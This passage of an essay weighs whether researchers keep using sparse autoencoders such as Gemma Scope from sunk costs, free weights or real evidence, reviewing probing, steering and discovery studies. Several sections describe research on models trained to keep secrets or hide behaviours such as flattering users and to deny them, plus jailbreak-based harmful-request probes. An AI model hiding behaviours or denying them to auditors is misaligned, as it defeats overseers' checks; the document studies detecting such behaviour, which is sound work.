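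Doody also expects the pull of sunk costs to fade once everyone knows that the bet has failed. DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results in March 2025, so it had little left to hide about the tasks it had tested. It is easier to tell a flattering story about discovery, because there is no agreed way to score it. Doody's argument could make it reasonable for a researcher to protect their standing in this way, but it gives nobody else a reason to pay for it. He concedes that someone whose main aim is to make as much money as possible should ignore sunk costs, as the textbooks say. So should a funder whose only aim is to learn how models work.

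A newer defence of letting past spending count applies when neither option is clearly better. IESE, the Spanish business school, describes work by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, who argue that people's preferences are often incomplete and that sticking with an earlier choice then helps them stay consistent. A group that can't tell whether SAEs or some other discovery method would serve it better might reasonably stay with SAEs, but this argument wouldn't justify using them on a task where a linear probe clearly works better.

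### The rule for using a tool that exists

Suppose a group has already spent S on method A and is thinking of switching to method B. Write V for the value the group expects from a method and C for the cost it still has to pay. Its overall result is

continue with A: V_A − C_A − S

switch to B: V_B − C_B − S

S appears in both lines, so it cancels. The group should continue with A only if V_A − C_A is greater than V_B − C_B. If A has several competitors, the group should compare it with the best of them.

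Most of the defences fit this rule. Information from past spending changes the estimate of V, and so does a reputation worth keeping. A group that has run out of money can't pay a large C. Kelly and Doody add to V the satisfaction of a worthwhile sacrifice or a good appearance, which matter to some people but which others may decline to count.

The following numbers are invented. An SAE project is worth 3 units to a researcher and takes 1 unit of effort, because she can download the weights. A rival method is worth 4 but takes 3 units of effort, because she has to build everything herself. The table also shows what happens if the rival's tools become freely available, and what would have happened if nobody had released the SAEs and training them had raised her effort to 3.

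| Invented case | SAE project | Rival method | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the SAE weights are free | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | SAE |
| Both sets of tools are free | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Rival |
| Neither is free | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Rival |

The rival is the better choice whenever the two methods get equal treatment. When only the SAE weights are free, the researcher is right to pick SAEs. She has no attachment to past spending and may not know what the weights cost. The company that released them also made her better off, since without them she would have settled for a net value of 1. But the field ends up using the less valuable method because only that method received a subsidy. Someone who saw researchers passing over a better method in the resulting papers might easily mistake this for a sunk cost fallacy.

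A matching subsidy would correct this distortion, but better reasoning by individual researchers wouldn't. For linear probes, the subsidy might consist of large shared sets of labelled examples, since collecting the labels is often the expensive part.

### The rule for building the next suite

Before anyone has trained a suite for a new model, its cost is not sunk and belongs in the calculation. Google DeepMind was in this position when it considered Gemma Scope 2. If F is the cost of building the suite, n the number of projects that will use it, and g the amount each project gains over the best it could have done without it, then the suite is worth

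n × g − F

and the builder should compare this with the best other use of the same resources.

In the invented example, suppose 40 projects want to study a new model that has no tools. Each could get a result worth 1 by using the rival method without help. An SAE suite would raise that to 2, a gain of 1 per project. If building the suite takes resources worth 30, its net value is 40 × 1 − 30 = 10, and a builder who considered only the suite would go ahead. But free tools for the rival method would raise each project's result from 1 to 3. If building them also takes resources worth 30, their net value is 40 × 2 − 30 = 50.

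Earlier spending can properly enter this calculation by reducing F. If the builder can reuse old training code and the suite now costs only 15, its worth rises to 25, which is still less than 50. A builder who went ahead anyway because the team had "already come so far" would be counting the same past work twice, once as a saving and once as a reason in itself.

The estimate of n also needs care. Downloads of an existing SAE suite show how many people use SAEs when the weights are free, but not how many would have used a rival method if it had free tools too. A builder who relies on downloads will therefore tend to subsidise the same method again.

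### Five explanations for continued use

Researchers might keep using SAEs for at least five reasons. Those who paid for the suites may be investing more because of what they have already spent. The weights may take so few resources to use that anyone would try them. Researchers may be locked in, staying with SAEs because switching is difficult, whether or not a better method exists. Teams may need to show funders that others have taken up their tools. Or SAEs may be good at something. Each explanation leads to different expectations about who will persist and what would make them stop.

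| Explanation | Who should persist most | What should reduce use |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | People who chose or built the suites | Handing the decision to someone else; a failure nobody can deny |
| Low marginal cost | Anyone who works on a model that has a suite | A new model without one; equally cheap rival tools |
| Lock-in | People with SAE skills and software, even on new models | Easy conversion to other methods; arrival of newcomers |
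| Showing uptake | Teams whose funding depends on visible use | Funders who ask for findings and ignore user counts |
| Real evidence | Anyone with a task that suits SAEs, including people who pay full price | A better method for those tasks |

A test for escalation would compare people who have seen the same results but bear different responsibility for the investment, as Staw's did. If escalation is occurring, builders should put more into SAEs than outsiders do, especially after bad news, and a new team leader should be quicker to stop. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this last idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for separating responsibility for the original decision from responsibility for later ones. Greater optimism among builders would be weak evidence of escalation on its own, because it could come from sunk costs or from knowing the method better. Only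 a record of how their forecasts turned out could distinguish the two.

Escalation might also occur in people who invested nothing themselves. Białek and colleagues cite research by Christopher Olivola in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake because someone else had put time and money into baking it. Outsiders who admire the work behind Gemma Scope could similarly be more inclined to keep using it. The difference between builders and outsiders would then shrink, and escalation would be harder to tell from the effect of free weights.

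If people use SAEs because trying an already trained one takes little extra effort, use should depend mostly on where trained SAEs are available and little on people's opinion of the method. Someone who thinks SAEs are mediocre may still try one that takes ten minutes to load. Use should be heavy on Gemma 2 and light on models without a suite of trained SAEs, and the people who built a suite should behave much like everyone else who studies the same model.

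Lock-in is easiest to see when a new model has no free SAE weights. Researchers who have built their software and habits around SAEs will train new ones at their own expense, even when people starting fresh would choose another method. We would therefore expect a student who began in 2026 to choose differently from one who began in 2023, even if both have read the same papers. If free weights were the only reason to use SAEs, the two would make the same choice.

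The need to show uptake applies to fewer people. It gives a team reason to promote its tools and to prefer results that are easy to count, such as downloads, demonstrations and lists of papers, especially when a grant or budget is up for renewal. It doesn't explain why a researcher with no stake in those numbers would use the tools. If it were the main reason for the search for new uses, there should be much more promotion than serious use by outsiders.

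If the evidence for SAEs is real, people with nothing invested in them should choose them even when they have to train their own. SAEs should still outperform competing methods when someone else runs the comparison and tunes those methods just as carefully. Researchers should also use SAEs more on tasks where they perform better and eventually stop using them where they perform worse.

The move towards discovery fits that last expectation, since SAEs had lost to simpler methods at detecting and controlling known concepts. It also fits escalation as Doody describes it, where people prefer tasks that make it hard to tell that the bet has failed. We can separate the two explanations by looking at how supporters of SAEs test their discoveries. People who follow the evidence will set tests that SAEs could fail, compare them with other discovery methods and report where SAEs lose. People protecting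 an investment will more often show only a few striking latents.

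## How open weights helped expose the method's limits

Between January and March 2025, three studies tested SAEs on practical tasks that they could fail, and all three used Gemma Scope. Its free weights made it easy for researchers to find faults in SAEs as well as to adopt them.

### Probing on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor. A probe on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations has thousands of inputs and can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample. Restricting the probe to a few meaningful latents reduces that risk.

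They took the activation at the last token of each text, in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and ran it through a Gemma Scope SAE. Then they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared it with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

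With enough SAE probes to choose from, one of them will beat a baseline by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improves the practitioner's results on fresh test data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without them.

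SAEs gave no advantage under the harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. The practitioner now picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets but still gained nothing on average. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because the validation labels were then unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

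The researchers also tried eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French sentences. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, they found that the latent didn't respond to the French version at all, so it was detecting an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

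Using layer 20 may have hurt the SAEs' results. The researchers chose it because the baselines did best there, and a concept that takes many latents to express in that layer might have a single clear latent in another.

The study also casts doubt on an earlier success. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this directly because they had no access to the dataset, but they found a possible explanation. Anthropic's SAE probes used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their 113 datasets, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a good way to combine information from all the tokens.

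### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. They chose Gemma 2 2B and 9B because trained SAEs already existed for these models. They drew their 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope. This should have favoured SAEs, since every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

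For each concept, the other methods could learn from 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not. A language model wrote the texts containing the concept, and each example cost less than a hundredth of a cent. In the steering test, each method pushed Gemma towards the concept while Gemma followed an ordinary instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low.

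| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The scores are averages over two layers of each model. Difference in means is about the simplest method. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

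SAEs were far behind at detecting concepts when Wu and colleagues used the labels to pick the latent, but most of the gap disappeared when they used the training examples instead. The dictionaries often contained a suitable latent, but the label pointed to a different one. This is only a modest defence of SAEs, because counting words did almost as well. Picking latents with the examples didn't help with steering, although SAEs steered better than linear probes. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

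Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on the labels in a 2026 retest that also used Gemma Scope and brought SAE steering close to LoRA's score. When they tried 100 random latents with Neuronpedia's labels, they scored about as poorly as Wu and colleagues, so better labels and better-chosen latents probably account for much of the improvement.

Their comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it sounds. They took LoRA's score from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on different concepts. Prompting did better on the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have as well. They also kept only the 50 best-scoring pairs of latent and label. Their result shows that Gemma Scope contains some latents that steer well, but it may not have one for the particular concept a user needs.

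### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they tested SAEs because they had invested a lot of energy in the method and had no list of a model's true concepts to check it against. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones hidden in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), because it mattered in practice and they thought SAEs might have an edge on it.

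The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and were trained on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests inside jailbreaks such as role-play. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. A separate set of 3,850 prompts used different sources, jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single Gemma Scope latent could fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected a probe that used only a few concepts to be harder to mislead.

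The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, which included none of the model's own replies. To address this weakness, the team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did about as well.

Another experiment suggests that some of the remaining gap arose because the SAE's reconstructions lost information about harmful intent. The team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction of each activation, without using individual latents. Its AUC was about 0.001 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for the training prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar prompts.

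SAEs did help the team find misleading clues in the data. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such clues before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They admit that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, but they think they could have found the clues without SAEs given more time.

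### DeepMind steps back

After these results and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They would still use SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, but put less effort into understanding and improving the method itself. They planned to study other subjects, such as how training changes a model and how to interpret models deliberately built to deceive. They suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs, because that much effort made the most sense when SAEs seemed more likely to transform interpretability. They might return to SAE research if somebody made significant progress on the method's main problems.

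This doesn't fit easily with a simple account of escalation. DeepMind had paid for Gemma Scope, and seven of the eight people who signed the March post had also signed the Gemma Scope paper. According to Staw's theory, these were the people most likely to invest more after bad news. Yet two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, helped produce the bad news. Both co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Wu and colleagues thank Nanda for advice on selecting latents.

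The team may not have lost much by stepping back. The weights stayed online, and much of the staff's skill was useful for other work. The post also won them some credit, since the forum where they published it added it to its curated selection and praised them for reporting negative results and changing course in response. Concern for reputation can make people stick with a failed approach, but here it may have made the approach easier to give up. We can't infer much from the decision about companies or academic groups that had built their plans around SAEs.

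### What the failures show about SAEs

Sam Marks objected that the probing experiments don't test whether SAEs break activations down well. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a probe restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs.

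Even a perfect SAE could do worse than a linear probe if the model has no single concept of harmful intent and represents it through, say, 50 narrower ones, such as violence, weapons and secrecy. The SAE would have a latent for each, but a probe limited to 20 latents would miss the other 30. A linear probe could combine all 50. Smith and colleagues take this possibility seriously and write that they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

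Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, replied that his change of mind did not rest on this experiment alone. Attempts to use SAEs for other tasks had failed too, including unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge). SAEs also missed some concepts, and some latents failed to activate on texts where they should have. The few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, Nanda wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He would have been content with SAEs coming a close second to probes, but the gap was large.

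Marks accepted that flaws such as poor reconstruction should count against SAEs in particular, for anyone who hadn't expected them. He also described a probing test he would consider fair, in which people choose which latents the probe may use by reading their labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of the tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly. A language model ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost. On the third task, all eight latents seemed necessary.

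Marks is right that failure with 20 latents doesn't prove that a dictionary is bad. But his argument doesn't cover the experiment with reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the SAE had kept. The Gemma Scope SAE lost information that the task needed, which a perfect SAE would have kept.

### Results from 2026

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues approached the same question by building artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, advantages that nobody has with a real model.

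In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs, including the one used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly found the most common features, which is worrying for safety audits, where the important concepts may be rare. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and another design recovered 3 out of 3,200, so the choice of design matters a great deal, at least on artificial data.

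The researchers also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions whose dictionaries were partly random. On how well their labels predicted latent activity, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs 0.90. The partly random versions scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

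Some of these dictionaries were only partly random. The strongest version let each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this left plenty of room to learn. With one half of the SAE frozen, the reconstructions explained only 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. In single-latent probing, however, even a frozen random dictionary matched a trained one at one level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and say they are not a verdict on the method.

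*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea behind SAEs but criticises their dictionaries. An SAE's encoder picks the active latents in one quick step, whereas older sparse coding methods solve a small optimisation problem for each activation. The paper compares the two on artificial data, testing them on combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training.

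The slower method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but did no better than the SAE when given a dictionary an SAE had learned. The main fault was therefore in the learned dictionary, where many directions were badly wrong. On Gemma 2 2B, slow inference with a separately learned dictionary outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. But the older way of learning dictionaries also failed on artificial data when the number of concepts grew large. If Gemma Scope's dictionaries have the same fault, finding new uses for the existing weights would not fix it, and researchers would have reason to look for a better way to learn dictionaries.

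Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies to find out why their conclusions differ. They found that the results depend heavily on the baseline, the labelled data each method receives and how researchers choose latents. In one test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, difference in means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. But the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. For a known concept, they recommend first trying a well-tuned probe, or a direction in the ordinary activations if the aim is control. They consider the case for SAEs stronger when people want to discover concepts they could not have named, which none of the three tests from early 2025 was designed to measure.

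### How much the free weights mattered

The first of the three tests came out about six months after Gemma Scope, and DeepMind changed course two months later. Free weights probably sped this up, though perhaps not mainly by saving money. Wu and colleagues needed SAEs for only four layers, which would have cost a few thousand dollars to train at the earlier rough estimate of $1,000 each. Kantamneni and colleagues saved more, because they tried many widths and levels of sparsity before settling on a few.

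Saving even a little effort can matter for this kind of research. A negative result usually helps a researcher's career less than a positive one, so fewer people will work hard to get one. Someone who believes in SAEs might spend months training a dictionary, but a sceptic is unlikely to do so just to show that it performs worse than logistic regression.

Open weights also made the failures harder to dismiss. If an outside group trains its own SAE and gets poor results, supporters can blame the training. Wu and colleagues, however, could say they had used the best SAEs available for Gemma. The same weights then helped supporters, since Jørgensen and Hansen could run them again with different labels. Outsiders didn't have this kind of access for Anthropic's positive result from 2024, so they could suggest why it might be misleading but couldn't repeat the test.

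Neuronpedia's labels also influenced which models researchers tested. Wu and colleagues left out the largest Gemma 2 model because nobody had published a list of concepts for its SAEs, although the weights were available.

Some criticism didn't need an open suite. Korznikov and colleagues had to control the training to compare learned dictionaries with random ones. They used an openly available model and a free software library, and each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre GPU.

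When studies rely on one suite, its faults can affect all of them. All three tests from early 2025 used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, so they provide less independent evidence than three tests of different suites would have. This weakens Nanda's appeal to the number of failures only somewhat, because Kantamneni and colleagues also used Llama Scope, and when they compared eight SAE designs, the newer ones were at most slightly better, by a margin that was not statistically significant.

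Researchers have since used the original study's 113 tasks to compare SAEs with one another. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses them to score newly trained SAEs and also reports results for Gemma Scope. Such comparisons are convenient for people who design SAEs, but they don't show whether SAEs add anything to ordinary probes, which is what the original study tested. A new design can rank above other SAEs and still perform worse than logistic regression.

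## How free weights lead to new uses

Free weights made it easy for sceptics to test SAEs, and they also help people who hope to find SAEs useful. Anyone with a question about Gemma 2 can load a Gemma Scope SAE and see within a day or so whether anything interesting turns up. Researchers tend to publish the attempts that work and rarely write up the rest. Supporters then describe the method by what those papers achieved. The stated purpose of SAEs can shift in this way even if nobody involved cares what the suites cost to build.

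### From a free download to a stated purpose

One example began in November 2024, before the disappointing results, when Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used Gemma Scope to study why language models make up facts (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each latent in every layer was active on known and unknown entities.

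Some latents responded almost only to names the model didn't know, whatever the type of entity. When the researchers amplified one of these in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying a latent for known names could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. A suite makes it practical to search every layer, and the team repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

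Free weights can also influence what people choose to study. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep a secret and compared ways of getting it out. They built every model on Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.3 70B, which already had public SAEs.

When McDougall and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, they wrote that the first suite had enabled safety research on hallucination, on secret knowledge in models and on training safer models. This is a fair description of how people had used the suite, but it omits that in the study of secret knowledge, SAEs helped less than simpler methods did. The most effective methods supplied some of the model's text, for instance by starting its reply with "My secret is" and letting it finish. They succeeded over 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of secret.

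### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues give the fullest restatement of what SAEs are for. Their paper first came out in 2025, and the reference list of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still has its original title, which advised using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". The 2026 conference version dropped the second half. The argument runs as follows:

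1. SAEs lost on tasks that start from a concept the user has already named, such as detection and steering.
2. SAEs succeeded on tasks that end with a concept the user couldn't have named in advance.
3. The losses therefore needn't discourage anyone from using SAEs for discovery.

A familiar idea can still be "unknown" in this sense. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing beforehand that it makes people click on a headline.

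Peng and colleagues also explain why the results might divide this way. An SAE's reconstruction can't hold more information about a text than the original activation, so a detector that relies on it starts at a disadvantage. Steering has to compete with prompting, and developers train chat models to follow prompts. But an SAE routinely lists thousands of concepts that might matter, which probes and prompts do poorly. Latents can also be unreliable and still be useful for discovery. A latent that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea of surprise. The researcher can then have a language model mark every headline for surprise instead of using the latent.

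Their leading example is their own method, from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). They start with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and clicks. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and train a small SAE on the embeddings. They then keep the latents that best predict the outcome and use a language model to describe each one.

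The wording may not match the latent exactly, so Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Let S be the gap in the average outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) between texts that have a property and texts that don't. Then

|S_label − S_latent| ≤ (1 − m) / p

Here m is the smaller of the label's precision and recall as a description of the latent, and p is the smaller of the share of texts without the labelled concept and the share on which the latent is inactive. Suppose precision and recall are both 90%, and the concept and the latent each turn up in 5% of texts. The two gaps can then differ by at most 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.11. The significant effects in the headline data ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, so this bound is too loose to help with the weaker ones. The main safeguard is checking the labels on new texts.

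Movva and colleagues did this with headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, generating 20 hypotheses for each. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant on texts held back for testing, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three rival methods. For example, headlines expressing surprise drew more clicks, and headlines containing a question to the reader drew fewer.

The other main example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used close relatives of SAEs to trace how a model reaches its answers. As Peng and colleagues recount, a model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, was active before the model started that line. The researchers confirmed with further experiments that the model was planning ahead. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for that.

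### How well the results divide

The three tests from early 2025 all started from named concepts, but SAEs have also succeeded with named concepts. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs steered well once researchers picked the right latents, and others that used SAEs to remove concepts from image generators. They accept that some readers will find their distinction too strong for this reason, and reply that such readers should still support more research on SAEs. That may be so, but these successes make the distinction a weaker explanation of the earlier failures.

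It matters more whether SAEs also fail at discovery. Peng and colleagues sorted results they had already seen into two groups, which is possible with almost any set of successes and failures. Studies published since then are a better test, and their results are mixed.

The most favourable study is *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025). They ran chatbots' answers through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which latents of Goodfire's public SAE became active. Comparing these records showed, for instance, that Grok-4 cleared up ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models. The SAE method found larger differences than language models that read the answers directly, and those models cost two to eight times as much to run. In another test, the team hid ten texts with odd patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary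 ones. The SAE method found the patterns, but whether a language model found them depended on the order of the texts.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with a stronger baseline. A language model listed differences between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt, and the researchers then grouped similar differences and summarised each group. The findings were about as accurate and interesting as those from the SAE method, and they described behaviour at a more useful level. For a new version of Google's Gemini, the baseline reported that the model used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. For another pair of models, only the baseline found that one gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

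SAEs did worst in a test of auditing. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% of the time with a tool that had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Goodfire's SAE helped little on any type of target.

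The agent may be partly responsible for that result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool brought up the right evidence, the agent could ignore it or fail to draw the right conclusion. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, also gave little benefit, so the problem isn't limited to SAEs. Still, an auditor looking for hidden behaviour needs a tool that works in practice.

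The study of secrets is harder to classify as either discovery or detection of a known concept. The auditor had to guess the user's gender, but it knew in advance that the secret was a gender and only had to choose between two answers, which makes the task close to detection. In practice, people can usually narrow down what they are looking for somewhat, and the more they can, the better simple methods are likely to work.

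SAEs look more competitive at discovery than at detection, where a linear probe nearly always matched or beat them. They have done best at summarising large collections of text, and much worse at finding what a particular model hides.

### Why the losses still matter for discovery

Even if the results divided perfectly, the losses could still matter. An SAE can lose to a probe because the probe is very good or because the SAE's dictionary lacks the concept. A missing concept is just as much a problem for discovery, since nobody can discover a concept through a dictionary that doesn't contain it.

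Checking suggestions afterwards catches false ones but not omissions. Kempf and colleagues admit that their evaluation scores the differences a method reports but can't detect any it missed. Omissions are a concern because Gemma Scope's reconstructions lost information about harmful intent, and SAEs trained on artificial data recovered mostly the common features.

How much missing concepts matter depends on the job. A political scientist who wants new ideas about Congress can use a dictionary that lacks many concepts, as long as some of the concepts it does contain are useful. A safety auditor may need to find one particular concept, and interesting findings about something else won't make up for missing it. Peng and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds much better for the political scientist.

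They also discuss the view that the most important problems, especially steering, involve known concepts. In reply, they list open questions in many fields, such as what information judges use in bail decisions and which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare. These are good questions, but they are about people, so a funder whose aim is safer AI could accept the whole argument and still spend less on SAEs.

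### An old hope and a new subject

For AI safety, the argument returns to one of the original hopes for SAEs, that they would help find unknown unknowns. In the discussion of the March 2025 post by Smith and colleagues, Neel Nanda wrote that this use "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". The post listed hypothesis generation among the "signs of life". DeepMind's researchers were therefore already narrowing their claims for SAEs when they published the negative results, rather than later, when they might have needed an excuse.

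The timing of the leading example also counts against the idea that researchers turned to discovery to rescue the tools. Movva and colleagues calculated their costs at January 2025 prices, so they had their method working before DeepMind published its results. They may have known that others were growing sceptical, but most of the setback came later, so they can't have been reacting to it.

People originally hoped these tools would help them understand AI models, whereas Movva and colleagues wanted to understand headlines and speeches. Jiang and colleagues make the change explicit by treating Llama as a "reader" that turns text into concepts, and they have no particular interest in Llama itself. Analyzing text is a clearer example of repurposing than auditing is, because hardly anybody cited uses such as analyzing restaurant reviews as a reason for building Gemma Scope.

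### Who used the free weights

If free weights explain the new uses, most of those uses should rely on public suites. If escalation explains them, the suites' builders should be prominent and optimistic. The table covers ten uses, a few of which need explaining. Peng and colleagues describe work by Adams and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on models of proteins and found latents that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies how further training changes a model. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) examines a neural network that runs auctions.

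| Use | Study | SAEs used | Builders of an open suite among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope | Rajamanoharan, Nanda |
| Hypothesis generation | Movva and colleagues | Their own | None |
| Tracing a model's reasoning | Lindsey and colleagues | Their own | None |
| Protein models | Adams and colleagues | Their own | None |
| Extracting secrets | Cywiński and colleagues | Gemma Scope, Goodfire's | Rajamanoharan, Nanda, Conmy |
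| Data analysis | Jiang and colleagues | Goodfire's | Smith, Nanda |
| Auditing for hidden behaviour | Sheshadri and colleagues | Goodfire's | Conmy |
| Comparing versions of a model | Kempf and colleagues | Public, adapting Jiang and colleagues' method | Nanda, Conmy |
| Effects of fine-tuning | *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* | Gemma Scope 2 | – |
| Auction mechanisms | *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* | Their own | – |

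Six of the ten studies used public weights. The ten are prominent or recent examples, not a random sample, so the proportion means little. But apart from Anthropic's work on its own model, the studies that trained their own SAEs were about things no suite covers. The auction study needed a dictionary of 512 latents for activations of 64 numbers, which nobody was likely to publish in advance. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise trains an SAE on the decisions of game-playing agents.

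Free weights therefore seem to explain much about which language models people study, but very little about the spread of SAEs to other fields. They can't explain the use of SAEs in hypothesis generation. Movva and colleagues needed one graphics card and about 18 minutes for the congressional speeches, including training the SAE, and the language models they used cost $1.29. Others have since built on the method, also without needing a suite. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts it so that researchers can account for other variables when choosing latents. Economists can train their own SAE or use an existing one. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) relies on an SAE already trained on an outside body of text.

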